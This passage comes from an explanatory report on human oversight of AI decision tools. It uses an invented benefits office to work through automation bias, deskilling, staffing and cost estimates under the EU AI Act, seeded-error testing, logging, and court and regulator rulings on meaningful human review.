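Even the very experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. But the AI was simulated and made errors far more often than a hospital should accept from a working product, so the figures do not predict how often radiologists make mistakes in a clinic. Drawing on the study, the EDPS suggests that hospitals might train radiologists and show them confidence levels. Both ideas are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them.

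A more recent experiment on brain scans found that experience gave stronger protection against AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the very experienced readers' share did not change. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of change among the very experienced readers could be due to chance.

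Other studies also suggest that people with less training are more easily misled by AI errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 among students. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable and calls for early teaching about AI's limits. Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people who judged tutoring decisions. When the AI gave a wrong label, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and lay people 75.5%. Both groups had completed a training module first, so the effect of that training is again unknown.

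For the benefits office, this supports assigning experienced caseworkers to the claims the tool handles worst and giving new staff more practice before they oversee it alone. There is little reason here to let senior staff skip the course.

The office may still do better with AI than without it. In the radiography study, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points, so at an error rate of 3% the gains would greatly outweigh the losses. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that in a randomised trial, a chatbot improved the accuracy of Los Angeles caseworkers by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the most difficult client scenarios. However, a better average does not help the people affected by the remaining errors, such as a claimant who loses her housing support.

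### Loss of skill

Overseers may also lose skills they no longer use, as Bainbridge warned. One interviewee who had handed everything to AI told Dissanayake and colleagues, "my coding skills are getting rusty." The most discussed measurement of such skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI detection in late 2021. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

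The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Critics pointed out that the total number of procedures, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and that busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but patients could have differed in other ways. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive whenever the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse.

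Vicente and Matute avoided some of these problems in their third experiment by assigning people at random. Participants who had used the AI without a warning picked up its mistake, and after it was switched off they still misjudged 24% of the misleading samples, compared with 6% for participants who had never used it. Warned participants misjudged 15%, which was not significantly different from the group without AI. The session took about 13 minutes, which is too short to show how long such habits last.

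Together, the two studies justify precautions more than alarm. The office could hide the score on 5% of claims, or 20 a day, and have caseworkers decide these by themselves to stay in practice. It should also record how accurately they decide claims before the tool arrives, since without that baseline nobody can later tell whether their skills have declined.

### How many people have had any training

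Surveys suggest that many workers have had no AI training. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, surveyed more than 5,000 workers in 11 EU countries in 2024. About four in ten saw a need to develop their AI skills, but only about 15% had taken part in AI training (*Skills empower workers in the AI revolution*, 2025). In a 2022 OECD survey of finance and manufacturing, more than half of the workers who used AI said their employer had provided or paid for training (Lane, Williams and Broecke, *The impact of AI on the workplace*, 2023). The two results are compatible because Cedefop asked workers in general, while the OECD figure covers only people who already used AI.

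Companies that sell AI services publish many more figures, but they usually have an interest in showing that customers need help. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, is one of the more careful studies. It surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 39% said they had received any AI training, at work or elsewhere. About two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

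These surveys count anyone with AI training, which might mean an hour on writing prompts, and they do not report overseers separately. A benefits office can get a more useful number from its own records by counting the people on the oversight rota who have completed the course for the current version of the tool.

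## Working out the staff time and finding the money

Checking the benefits office's 400 daily claims takes 40 staff hours at six minutes a claim. A caseworker on a seven-hour day might spend six hours checking and the rest on breaks, meetings and reports, so the office would need about seven caseworkers at work each day. At one minute a claim, the total falls to six hours and 40 minutes, which one person could nearly manage. The office could describe either arrangement as "human review of every claim".

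The six-minute figure is invented, and an office should replace it with its own. It can time caseworkers during the pre-release trial as they open each file, compare it with the score and reach their own view. Timing them later, during ordinary work, is less useful because caseworkers who are short of time will already have learned to check quickly.

### What the office gets for its hours

| What overseers check | Hours a day | Overseers at work | Wrong scores they see, out of 12 |
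| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 400 claims, six minutes each | 40 | 6.7 | 12 |
| All 400 claims, one minute each | 6.7 | 1.1 | 12, but very briefly |
| A random 10% (40 claims), six minutes each | 4 | 0.7 | 1.2 on average |
| All 80 self-employed claims, six minutes each | 8 | 1.3 | 8 |
| All 80 self-employed claims and a random 10% of the rest, six minutes each | 11.2 | 1.9 | 8.4 on average |

Overseers will miss some of the errors in the scores they check. If they catch three-quarters, they will correct nine wrong scores a day when they spend six minutes checking every score, and about one a day when they check a random 10%.

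The random sample takes little staff time, and after a few weeks it gives the office a fair estimate of the tool's error rate. It protects very few claimants, though, because almost 11 of the day's 12 wrong scores go out unchecked. On more than a quarter of days the sample will contain no errors, and an overseer could easily conclude that the tool is working perfectly.

The last arrangement in the table looks like the best value. Two people see 70% of the errors in 28% of the time of a full check. It works only because the office knows that the tool does badly on self-employed claims. The office also checks a sample of other claims to see whether errors have started to appear elsewhere.

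Six hours of checking a day may be too much for one person. Langer and colleagues list maximum durations for oversight tasks among the details of job design that are still unspecified. If the office set a limit of four hours a day, a full check would need ten people. This need not cost much more if they spend the rest of the day on other useful work, such as deciding claims by hand.

### Absence, training and difficult claims

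To have seven overseers at work, the office must employ more than seven. Suppose it is open 250 days a year, and each overseer misses 25 days for holidays, ten for illness and five for training. Each overseer then works 210 days, so the office needs to employ 1.19 overseers for every one at work.

Some claims also take longer than six minutes. If 20 claims a day each need another 15 minutes, perhaps for a phone call to the claimant, they add five hours. The total is then 45 hours a day, which takes 7.5 people at work and nine on the payroll. A manager who divided 40 hours by a seven-hour day would have hired six.

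The number of claims also varies from day to day. On a day with 480 claims, the same staff would have about five minutes for each. The office should decide in advance whether the extra claims can wait until the next day, because otherwise the overseers will probably shorten every check.

### When oversight uses up the saving

Suppose that before the office bought the tool, caseworkers spent an average of 12 minutes on each claim, or 80 hours a day in total, which took 16 employees. With nine overseers, the office needs seven fewer people, which saves €350,000 a year if each one costs €50,000. If the licence, maintenance and training materials cost €200,000 a year, the office still saves about €150,000.

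| Minutes per check | Overseers on the payroll | Yearly saving after the tool's costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.3 | €480,000 |
| 3 | 5.0 | €350,000 |
| 6 | 8.9 | €150,000 |
| 8 | 11.6 | €10,000 |
| 10 | 14.2 | A loss of €120,000 |

Each extra minute per claim costs about €66,000 a year, and the saving disappears at a little over eight minutes. The table also shows why a manager short of money will want shorter checks. Cutting them from six minutes to one would more than triple the saving, but the extra €330,000 would come from less careful checking, with no improvement in the tool.

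In the Commission's public consultation before the AI Act, some respondents argued that an oversight requirement should not cancel out the advantages of using AI. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, report that this concern was partly about services that a system can provide much more cheaply without continuous human involvement. The objection is reasonable where mistakes are minor and easy to reverse. It is much weaker for housing support, and an office that can afford the tool only by leaving refusals unchecked has a good reason not to buy it.

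The office might sensibly keep a tool that saved no money if it led to fewer wrong decisions.

McClune argues that oversight should cost a little at first and save a great deal later. Whether it does depends on how many errors the checks find. Suppose the office later spends four hours on appeals and corrections for each wrong score that gets through, the same time as 40 checks. Forty checks of self-employed claims will include four wrong scores on average, so overseers make up the time spent checking if they catch just one. The same number of checks on other claims will include an average of only half a wrong score, so they take more staff time than they save even if overseers catch every error.

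That calculation leaves out what the claimants lose. A family that wrongly loses its housing support loses far more than the value of four hours of a caseworker's time. If a claimant never appeals, the error costs the office nothing, however badly it affects them. The office can use the staff-time figures to decide where to start checking, but they are a poor reason to stop checking.

Savings can also shrink after the office has counted them, for example if it has to hire dismissed staff back as contractors. McClune cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will rehire 30% of the employees they replace with AI by 2029. If four of the office's nine overseers were contractors at €75,000 each instead of employees at €50,000, the yearly saving would fall from €150,000 to €50,000.

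### The hours that AI agents take

The same calculation applies to an AI agent that asks for approval. In the earlier example, a caseworker who reviewed only the agent's riskier requests still spent 42 minutes of every hour on them. Over six hours that is 4.2 hours a day, or about €42,000 a year including cover for absence. If two people had to check all 120 requests an hour, the cost would be about €119,000. The agent saves the office money only if it reduces other costs by more than the cost of review.

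Employers often do not know how long their staff spend supervising agents. Anthropic has published some of the few large-scale figures on how people use agents, based on about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

The 20 hours a week include writing instructions and any other work people do in the tool, not just supervision. The figure also covers users in general, many of whom have probably chosen to use the tool heavily. An employer therefore cannot work out an oversight budget by multiplying its number of staff by 20 hours. But if a quarter of that time went on checking the agent's work, each person would spend five hours a week on it, or more than half a working day.

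By comparing tasks with freelance job postings, Anthropic also estimates that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% over the seven months. If people give agents more valuable work, some mistakes will probably cost more. An employer should therefore be slow to assume that better agents will need fewer hours of supervision.

A benefits office could get its own figure by asking staff to record their time for two weeks, with separate entries for instructing the agent, checking its work and correcting it. Correction time matters most when the office compares the agent with doing the work by hand, because people tend to forget it when they estimate the time saved.

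### What the EU's cost estimates include

The European Commission paid for an estimate of what oversight would cost before it proposed the AI Act. Renda and colleagues arrived at €7,764 a year for an average AI system:

| Item | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- |
| A tenth of an experienced data scientist's time | €6,400 |
| Extra software | €500 |
| 27 hours of administrative work, including eight for staff training, at €32 an hour | €864 |

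They said this was uncertain because they did not know how many existing systems had too little oversight, what kind of oversight regulators would consider meaningful, or whether providers would have to redesign their systems. Most of the experts at a workshop for the study also thought €32 an hour was too low for people who work on AI.

A larger problem for deployers is that the estimate does not depend on how many outputs the system produces. A tenth of a person's six-hour day is 36 minutes, or about five seconds for each of 400 claims. That might be enough time for a data scientist to watch for unusual patterns in the totals, but not for anyone to open each claimant's file.

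When the Commission proposed the Act, it expected an organisation using a high-risk system to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on oversight, again about a tenth of a full-time post. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) puts the overall cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, but that range covers suppliers' costs and excludes the time users spend on oversight.

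The official estimates include only a token amount of the deployer's continuing staff time. For the benefits office, nine overseers would cost €450,000 a year, more than 50 times the €8,000 at the top of the Commission's range. The office is an invented example in which overseers fully check every claim, and a company that uses AI to shortlist candidates for a few jobs a year might well stay within €8,000. A legislator assessing the cost of oversight would need estimates for both kinds of deployer.

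Renda and colleagues also include €62,400 a year for "oversight" in the cost of conformity assessment. This would pay one full-time employee to maintain the provider's quality management system and keep its documents up to date, not to check outputs.

Trade groups and journalists often quote larger sums. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, warns that a small or medium-sized firm developing a high-risk system could pay up to €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year after that. It attributes these figures to the Commission's analysis. The €319,000 matches the top of a range in Renda and colleagues for a firm with 50 employees and no existing quality management system. That range includes audits by a notified body, but most providers of Annex III systems can assess themselves instead. The figure is also a developer's cost, so a benefits office can't use it to work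 out how many caseworkers to hire.

CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the study, has objected to another misuse of its results, the Center for Data Innovation's estimate that the Act would cost more than €30 billion. CEPS replied that the think tank appeared to have applied the study's highest costs to all AI investment, although the main requirements cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total.

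Later figures do not fill the gap. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with its Omnibus proposal, reuses the 2021 estimates and adds a cost of up to €1,000 per company for the AI literacy duty, on top of training that companies would provide anyway. For comparison, five days of training a year for nine overseers would cost the benefits office about €10,700 in wages alone. The Commission's table of savings has no entry for overseers' time because the proposal left the duty to assign them unchanged.

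Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission a figure of €23,850 to €40,400 for each system already subject to product-safety rules. Mills does not identify the source document or give a separate amount for human oversight, so the figure is not a sound basis for a staffing budget.

### Who pays the overseers

Providers pay to build the oversight tools and write the instructions, then recover at least part of this cost through the price. To divide costs between sectors, Renda and colleagues assumed that developers, deployers and end users would eventually share them equally. That may be reasonable for software and documents, but it does not describe the wages of people who check outputs, which the deployer pays every month. With equal shares, a deployer would pay about €2,600 of the €7,764, enough for less than three weeks of one overseer's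 time.

A provider could agree to cover more of the cost of checking. For example, the benefits office could negotiate a contract in which the licence fee falls if the tool's error rate exceeds 3%, since more errors mean more checking. This would give the provider a reason to fix the errors on self-employed claims, which the office currently pays for.

When the deployer is a public body, taxpayers ultimately pay, but the money still has to come from a particular budget. The Commission's 2021 summary estimates that each member state would need between one and 25 full-time posts at the authorities that supervise the Act, for staff who would inspect deployers and providers. The estimate does not include the overseers that hospitals, schools and benefits offices would need, so a town council could not use those posts to meet its own staffing needs.

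If the budget is too small, overseers may end up working unpaid hours. Suppose the office employs enough people to have five overseers at work each day, each with 80 claims to check. At six minutes a claim, each overseer needs eight hours but has only six. They can shorten the checks, let claims pile up or work two extra hours. If all five stay late without pay, they work 2,500 unpaid hours a year, worth about €85,000 at their normal hourly cost.

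Unpaid work of this kind makes oversight look cheaper than it is, and it can last only as long as the overseers put up with it. The office can look for unpaid work in the system's logs. If caseworkers regularly approve claims after their shift has ended, or if their checks become much shorter in the last hour, the staffing plan is wrong. Managers should use these logs to correct the plan, not to discipline individuals, because caseworkers who fear discipline will learn to approve claims before they go home.

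### Staff and money in the code of practice for AI models

The EU has been more specific about resources in its guidance to companies that develop the most capable AI models. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies that sign it show that they comply with the AI Act. Commitment 8 covers who manages "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

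The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains that the commitment requires a company to assign four kinds of responsibility: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under Measure 8.2, the company must also give the people who hold them appropriate resources, including staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power.

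"Appropriate" is as vague as the "necessary support" that Article 26 of the AI Act requires from deployers, and a company could still provide too little. But a company that has signed the code cannot argue that money is a separate matter, as a deployer could try to do under Article 26, which does not mention money or staff numbers.

There are reasons to treat model developers and deployers differently. A few large companies develop the most capable models, while deployers range from national agencies to small employers, and a detailed staffing rule that suits one deployer could be unsuitable for another. The people covered by the code also manage the risks of a whole model and do not check decisions about individual claimants. Still, Measure 8.2 contains no numbers, so a similar list for deployers could apply to organisations of any size. The Commission could include one in its forthcoming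 guidelines on Article 26.

A benefits office does not have to wait for this. It could write its own list before it buys the tool:

| Resource | Entry in the office's budget |
| --- | --- |
| Staff | Nine overseers, who together provide 45 hours of checking a day |
| Money | €450,000 a year for their pay, and a reserve for overtime on busy days |
| Information and knowledge | Claimants' files, the provider's list of known failures and five days of training a year |
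| Computing | A separate copy of the tool for practice and tests |

The director should sign the list because she, unlike the overseers, can change the budget. If she will pay for only five of the nine, the office will know before it signs the contract that it must either cut each check to three minutes or leave about half the claims unchecked.

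## Checking that the oversight works

Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers override 12 of the day's 400 scores, and the tool happens to have got exactly 12 scores wrong. Their manager might conclude that they caught every mistake, but the same count could come from very different days:

| | Wrong scores corrected | Correct scores changed | Wrong decisions sent out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
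| All 12 overrides fall on wrong scores | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Six fall on wrong scores, six on correct ones | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| All 12 fall on correct scores | 0 | 12 | 24 |

The override rate is 3% in every row. With six good and six bad overrides, the office sends out as many wrong decisions as the tool would have made alone. With 12 bad overrides, it sends out twice as many. The office can't tell these days apart without knowing the right answers, so it has to find them for at least some claims.

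The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" if people's active involvement improves decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Courts and data protection authorities have mostly ruled on whether human involvement was meaningful. The office also has to measure the effect of oversight. Gaube and colleagues would judge that effect by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

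### What to log

AESIA advises recording both the action the system proposed and the one the person finally took. Without the proposal, nobody can later tell an override from an acceptance. The benefits office should also record:

- the version of the tool and the confidence figure it displayed
- when the caseworker opened the file, which documents she looked at and when she decided
- her reason, if she departed from the score
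- the result of any later audit, complaint or appeal.

The result of an appeal is easy to leave out because it arrives months later, often in another department's files. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for six months, but the result may arrive after that, so the office should keep the logs longer where data protection law allows.

### Five measures and their faults

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
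| --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate | A sudden change in the tool or the staff | It counts good and bad overrides alike |
| Time per case | Checks too short to be real | A caseworker can open a file without reading it |
| Share of real errors caught | How well oversight protects claimants | Someone must first find the errors that everybody missed |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | Harm that overseers add | The caseworker may have known something the auditor did not |
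| Outcomes on appeal | Errors that nobody in the office noticed | Many people with a wrong decision never appeal |

The Dutch data protection authority's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) recommends tracking the override rate as a starting point for further investigation. The rate can support little more than that, because if it falls from 3% to 1%, the provider may have fixed the tool or the caseworkers may have stopped reading. Poland's rate of 0.58% was suspicious mainly because of what researchers learned about counsellors' working conditions.

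A target for overrides would make matters worse, since caseworkers could meet it by changing correct scores. A test with known errors is better proof that reviewers can override the system than how often they do so, because a more accurate tool gives them fewer reasons to override it. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), a blog post from a training company, instead suggests that reviewers should depart from the system often enough to prove that they can.

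The office should track the share of checks that took less time than caseworkers needed just to read the file in the pre-release trial. Average time per case can obscure rushed checks. If caseworkers spend one minute on half the claims and 11 minutes on the other half, the average is still six minutes. Very short times are good evidence that nobody checked, but long times are only weak evidence that someone did, because a caseworker who knows about the timer can leave a file open without reading it.

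To find the errors that everybody missed, an auditor has to re-decide some of the claims where the caseworker accepted the score, without seeing the score or the first decision. Suppose 60 of the office's 2,000 weekly scores are wrong. Caseworkers override 60 scores, and the auditor finds that 45 of those overrides were right, which leaves 15 wrong scores among the 1,940 accepted claims. The auditor can reread 40 of these claims a week in ten hours, and in most weeks will find no errors.

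After 25 weeks she will have reread 1,000 accepted claims and found perhaps eight errors, which suggests about 390 errors among all 48,500. The caseworkers corrected 1,125 in the same period, so they caught roughly 74% of the errors. Because this estimate is based on only eight missed errors, the true share could easily be anywhere from 60% to 87%. Half a year of auditing therefore gives a useful but rough estimate, and the office would have to add the auditor's hours to its staffing plan.

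Even a low rate of wrongly changed scores matters, because the tool gets so many scores right. If caseworkers catch 70% of the 12 daily errors, they prevent 8.4 wrong decisions. If they also wrongly change 1% of the 388 correct scores, they add 3.9 wrong decisions, leaving 7.5 a day instead of 12. If they wrongly changed a little over 2%, they would add as many wrong decisions as they prevented. Gaube and colleagues' most demanding standard, "synergy", requires that oversight also reduce the risks people introduce by intervening.

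An auditor can misjudge these overrides. If a caseworker phoned a claimant and learned that he had lost his job the day before, her override will look wrong to anyone who reads only the file. The one-line reason she gave for it prevents the auditor from making that mistake.

Appeals provide information that no internal check can supply, but the people who appeal are not representative of everyone who was refused. Suppose 100 people receive refusals, ten appeal and six win. The number of wrong refusals is probably higher than six, because some people with strong cases never appeal, but lower than 60, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A survey by the Dutch authority found that nearly two in five residents did not know of their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). A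 fall in appeals may therefore mean that decisions have improved, or only that the refusal letter has become more confusing.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that the office inserts to see whether caseworkers catch it. The office already knows the right answer, so it gets a result in weeks instead of half a year. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens compares the method to mystery shopping and suggests repeating it regularly. It also suggests having reviewers make some decisions without the algorithm.

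Suppose the office seeds three errors a day for 20 working days, 60 in all, and caseworkers catch 42. The catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 80%, which is the range of true rates reasonably consistent with that result. If caseworkers catch real errors as often as seeded ones, they would miss about 3.6 of the 12 wrong claims each day. They would miss about 5.2 a day if the true rate were 57%, and about 2.4 if it were 80%.

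At six minutes each, checking 60 seeded claims takes the office six hours a month. Halving the width of the interval would take about 240 seeded claims and 24 hours. Sixty claims a month is probably enough to notice a serious decline, and the office can combine several months for a more exact figure.

The results are too imprecise to rank individuals. If five caseworkers share the 60 errors equally, each sees 12. One who catches eight has a catch rate of 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 86%, so she may be better at catching errors than a colleague who caught ten.

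The 70% figure applies to real errors only to the extent that the seeded errors resemble them. A missing signature is easier to spot than an accountant's unusual treatment of a self-employed person's expenses. The office should copy errors that audits and appeals have uncovered, and place about two-thirds of them in self-employed people's claims, since eight of the 12 real errors affect those claimants. Even then, it can test only for kinds of error that somebody has already noticed.

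Seeding too many errors also distorts the result. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people looking for objects in pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. If every fifth score in a test were wrong, caseworkers would probably catch a larger share of the errors than they do in their normal work. Adding three errors a day raises the benefits office's error rate only from 3% to 3.7%, which should barely change what caseworkers expect.

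Staff may resent the tests. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly, and that much depends on how the organisation conducts and explains it. The benefits office could announce that it seeds errors, tell each caseworker promptly what she missed and show managers only the team's results.

### Test environments or live work

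AESIA's forced-error mode, which seeds errors for operators to catch, works only in test environments, since using it in production could lead to a real error. The deployer uses it before release and for training. In AESIA's example, a system for granting aid proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official must notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right range.

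At airports, software known as threat image projection inserts false pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real passengers' bags while screeners are working. When a screener reports the object, the software notifies her that it was false. It also notifies her if she misses it. She then checks the real image, so the false threat doesn't affect the passenger.

The two practices differ mainly in the consequences of a miss. An airport screener who misses a false gun lets through a harmless bag. A caseworker who misses a false refusal may stop a family's housing support, and a doctor who misses a false insulin dose, AESIA's other example, could seriously injure a patient. However, as in a trial before release, people who know they are being tested will probably catch more errors than they would on a busy working day.

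The office could insert invented claimants into the live queue instead of changing the scores of real ones. The software would have to keep these claims out of the official statistics and automatically block every payment and letter for them, so no family could lose money through the test. This still departs from AESIA's advice, which is not binding, and the office should try it only after confirming that the block works. Oversight of decisions like the insulin dose should be checked in a test environment instead.

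### The weekly review and the decision to suspend

The dedicated overseer can run the routine, with a fixed time for each part:

| How often | What to examine |
| --- | --- |
| Daily | Errors among the first 50 claims, gaps in the rota and the backlog |
| Weekly | Overrides by type of claimant and reason, 40 accepted claims, the shortest checks and new complaints |
| Monthly | The catch rate for seeded errors, and differences between groups of claimants |
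| After each update | All of the above, compared with the previous version |

Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* (2026) reports that the ICO expects organisations that use automated decisions in hiring to carry out regular testing and monthly checks for bias.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns organisations not to leave reviewers responsible for overseeing the whole process. So if the weekly review shows that self-employed claimants are losing money, the director has to act.

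The office should agree on its responses before it sees any results, because stopping the tool is expensive and managers will find reasons to wait. It might write them down like this:

| Finding | Response | Whom to tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new kind of error appears twice in a week | Recheck similar claims from the past month | Provider |
| Caseworkers catch fewer than 35 of 60 seeded errors | Give each caseworker fewer claims, and decide refusals by hand until the rate recovers | Director |
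| No trained overseer is on shift | Hold all refusals | Director |
| The tool may endanger claimants' rights even when staff follow the instructions | Suspend it | Provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority |
| A serious incident occurs, such as refusals that break the law against discrimination | Suspend the tool and preserve the logs | Provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority |

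If the true catch rate were still 70%, the office would fall below the threshold of 35 by chance in only about one month in 50. The last two rows reflect the duties in Article 26 of the EU AI Act, but immediate suspension after every serious incident is a precaution that goes beyond the article's wording.

A useful report to the provider includes the tool's version, the date when staff first saw the problem, the number of claims they checked and the number affected, and a few examples with names removed. The provider can't investigate a complaint as vague as "the scores seem wrong lately". A report to the authority should also explain what has happened to the affected claimants and whether the tool is still running. The office should test the provider's fix on the claims that exposed the fault before restarting the tool.

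### What courts have made of human involvement

An organisation may also have to prove to a court that people really took part in its decisions. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola brought the best-known Dutch cases. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. It told the Amsterdam District Court that a specialist team had investigated the drivers and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021 the court accepted this as human involvement.

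In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed and considered the employees' part in the decisions little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and the drivers had no proper chance to respond before losing their accounts. In the Ola case, the court found that Ola's system docked drivers' pay for supposedly invalid journeys without any human involvement, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied.

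The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. This can apply even if a bank employee signs the refusal. The EDPS cites the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements.

Training can count as evidence too. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

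### The Uber fine of 2026

The Dutch data protection authority announced its largest penalty for automated decisions on 21 August 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

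France's data protection authority, CNIL, which cooperated on the case, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". This makes the case simpler than the 2023 one, in which judges had to assess a review that Uber said had taken place. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human".

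Uber has appealed. Hennis reports that the company considers the fine disproportionate and says that people now take part in these decisions and drivers can challenge them. There was still no final judgment in October, and PPC Land cites an analysis from May that found close to 40% of all GDPR fines, by value, annulled or under challenge. The decision is a clear warning to companies with no human review, but it gives less guidance to companies whose staff review quickly or badly.

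The law may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that text.

### Current guidance from data protection authorities

The most specific current guidance is a British draft from 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). For human involvement to be meaningful, the person should:

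- review the decision at a point where she can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence it
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors.

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every decision about a person, and the organisation should keep a record of her involvement. The ICO considers ad hoc spot checks insufficient because some decisions will go out unchecked.

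In the benefits office's cheapest good plan, overseers check all 80 self-employed claims and a tenth of the rest. Sampling can be a sensible way to find errors, but on the ICO's reasoning, the other 288 decisions each day are solely automated, and approving a benefit is as significant in law as refusing it. British law would still allow many such decisions with safeguards, while an office in the EU would need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

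The draft was not final by late 2026. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance seems needed, since ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, finished its guidance in July 2025. Its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) describes the guidance as a set of practical questions about people, technology, process and governance, and notes that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome. The earlier draft also recommends giving reviewers access to information the algorithm lacks. For example, a manager might see that a warehouse worker the software flagged for lateness had been at the dentist.

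The rulings and guidance treat particular kinds of evidence as follows:

| Evidence of human involvement | Response |
| --- | --- |
| A company says that a specialist team reviews each case | Rejected by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal without proof of the team's knowledge |
| An employee formally takes the final decision | Not enough for the EU's Court of Justice if she draws strongly on a score |
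| Staff check some of the decisions | Not enough for the ICO (draft) |
| People designed the system or entered the data | Does not count for the ICO (draft) |
| A person reviews the case only after the decision has taken effect | Too late for the ICO (draft) |
| A manager examines attendance data before deciding to issue a warning | Accepted by the ICO as an example (draft) |

None of these authorities asks for a particular catch rate. The office could answer most of their questions from its ordinary records. Training certificates and test results show what reviewers know, the log shows what they opened and when, and overrides with recorded reasons show that they could change the outcome.

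### Signs that oversight has failed

Logs can show that oversight is failing long before a court rules on it. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at the American health insurer Cigna rejected claims. Software compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and passed any mismatch to a doctor for a decision. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

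That comes to about 100 hours for all 300,000 denials. At that pace, one caseworker would finish the benefits office's 400 claims in eight minutes. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors did not open the patients' files and could submit denials in batches of 50. Cigna objected that the software was a simple sorting tool and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they came after treatment. But patients could still have to pay the bill, and 1.2 seconds is too short for anyone to form a medical opinion.

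Internal documents showed that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal these decisions. Appeals were therefore unlikely to correct many of them, and a low number of appeals would have looked like success.

Patients sued in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue. Since January 2025, California law has required a qualified clinician, rather than software, to decide whether care is medically necessary. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually and use independent judgement. Neither law sets a minimum review time, so a regulator would still need the insurer's logs to find out whether a doctor had read the file.

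In a benefits office, the signs would probably be less extreme:

- caseworkers approve claims in bursts
- someone has overridden nothing for months, even among self-employed claimants
- the same pasted sentence explains dozens of overrides
- checks get shorter whenever the backlog grows
- nobody has ever stopped the tool, even in a drill.

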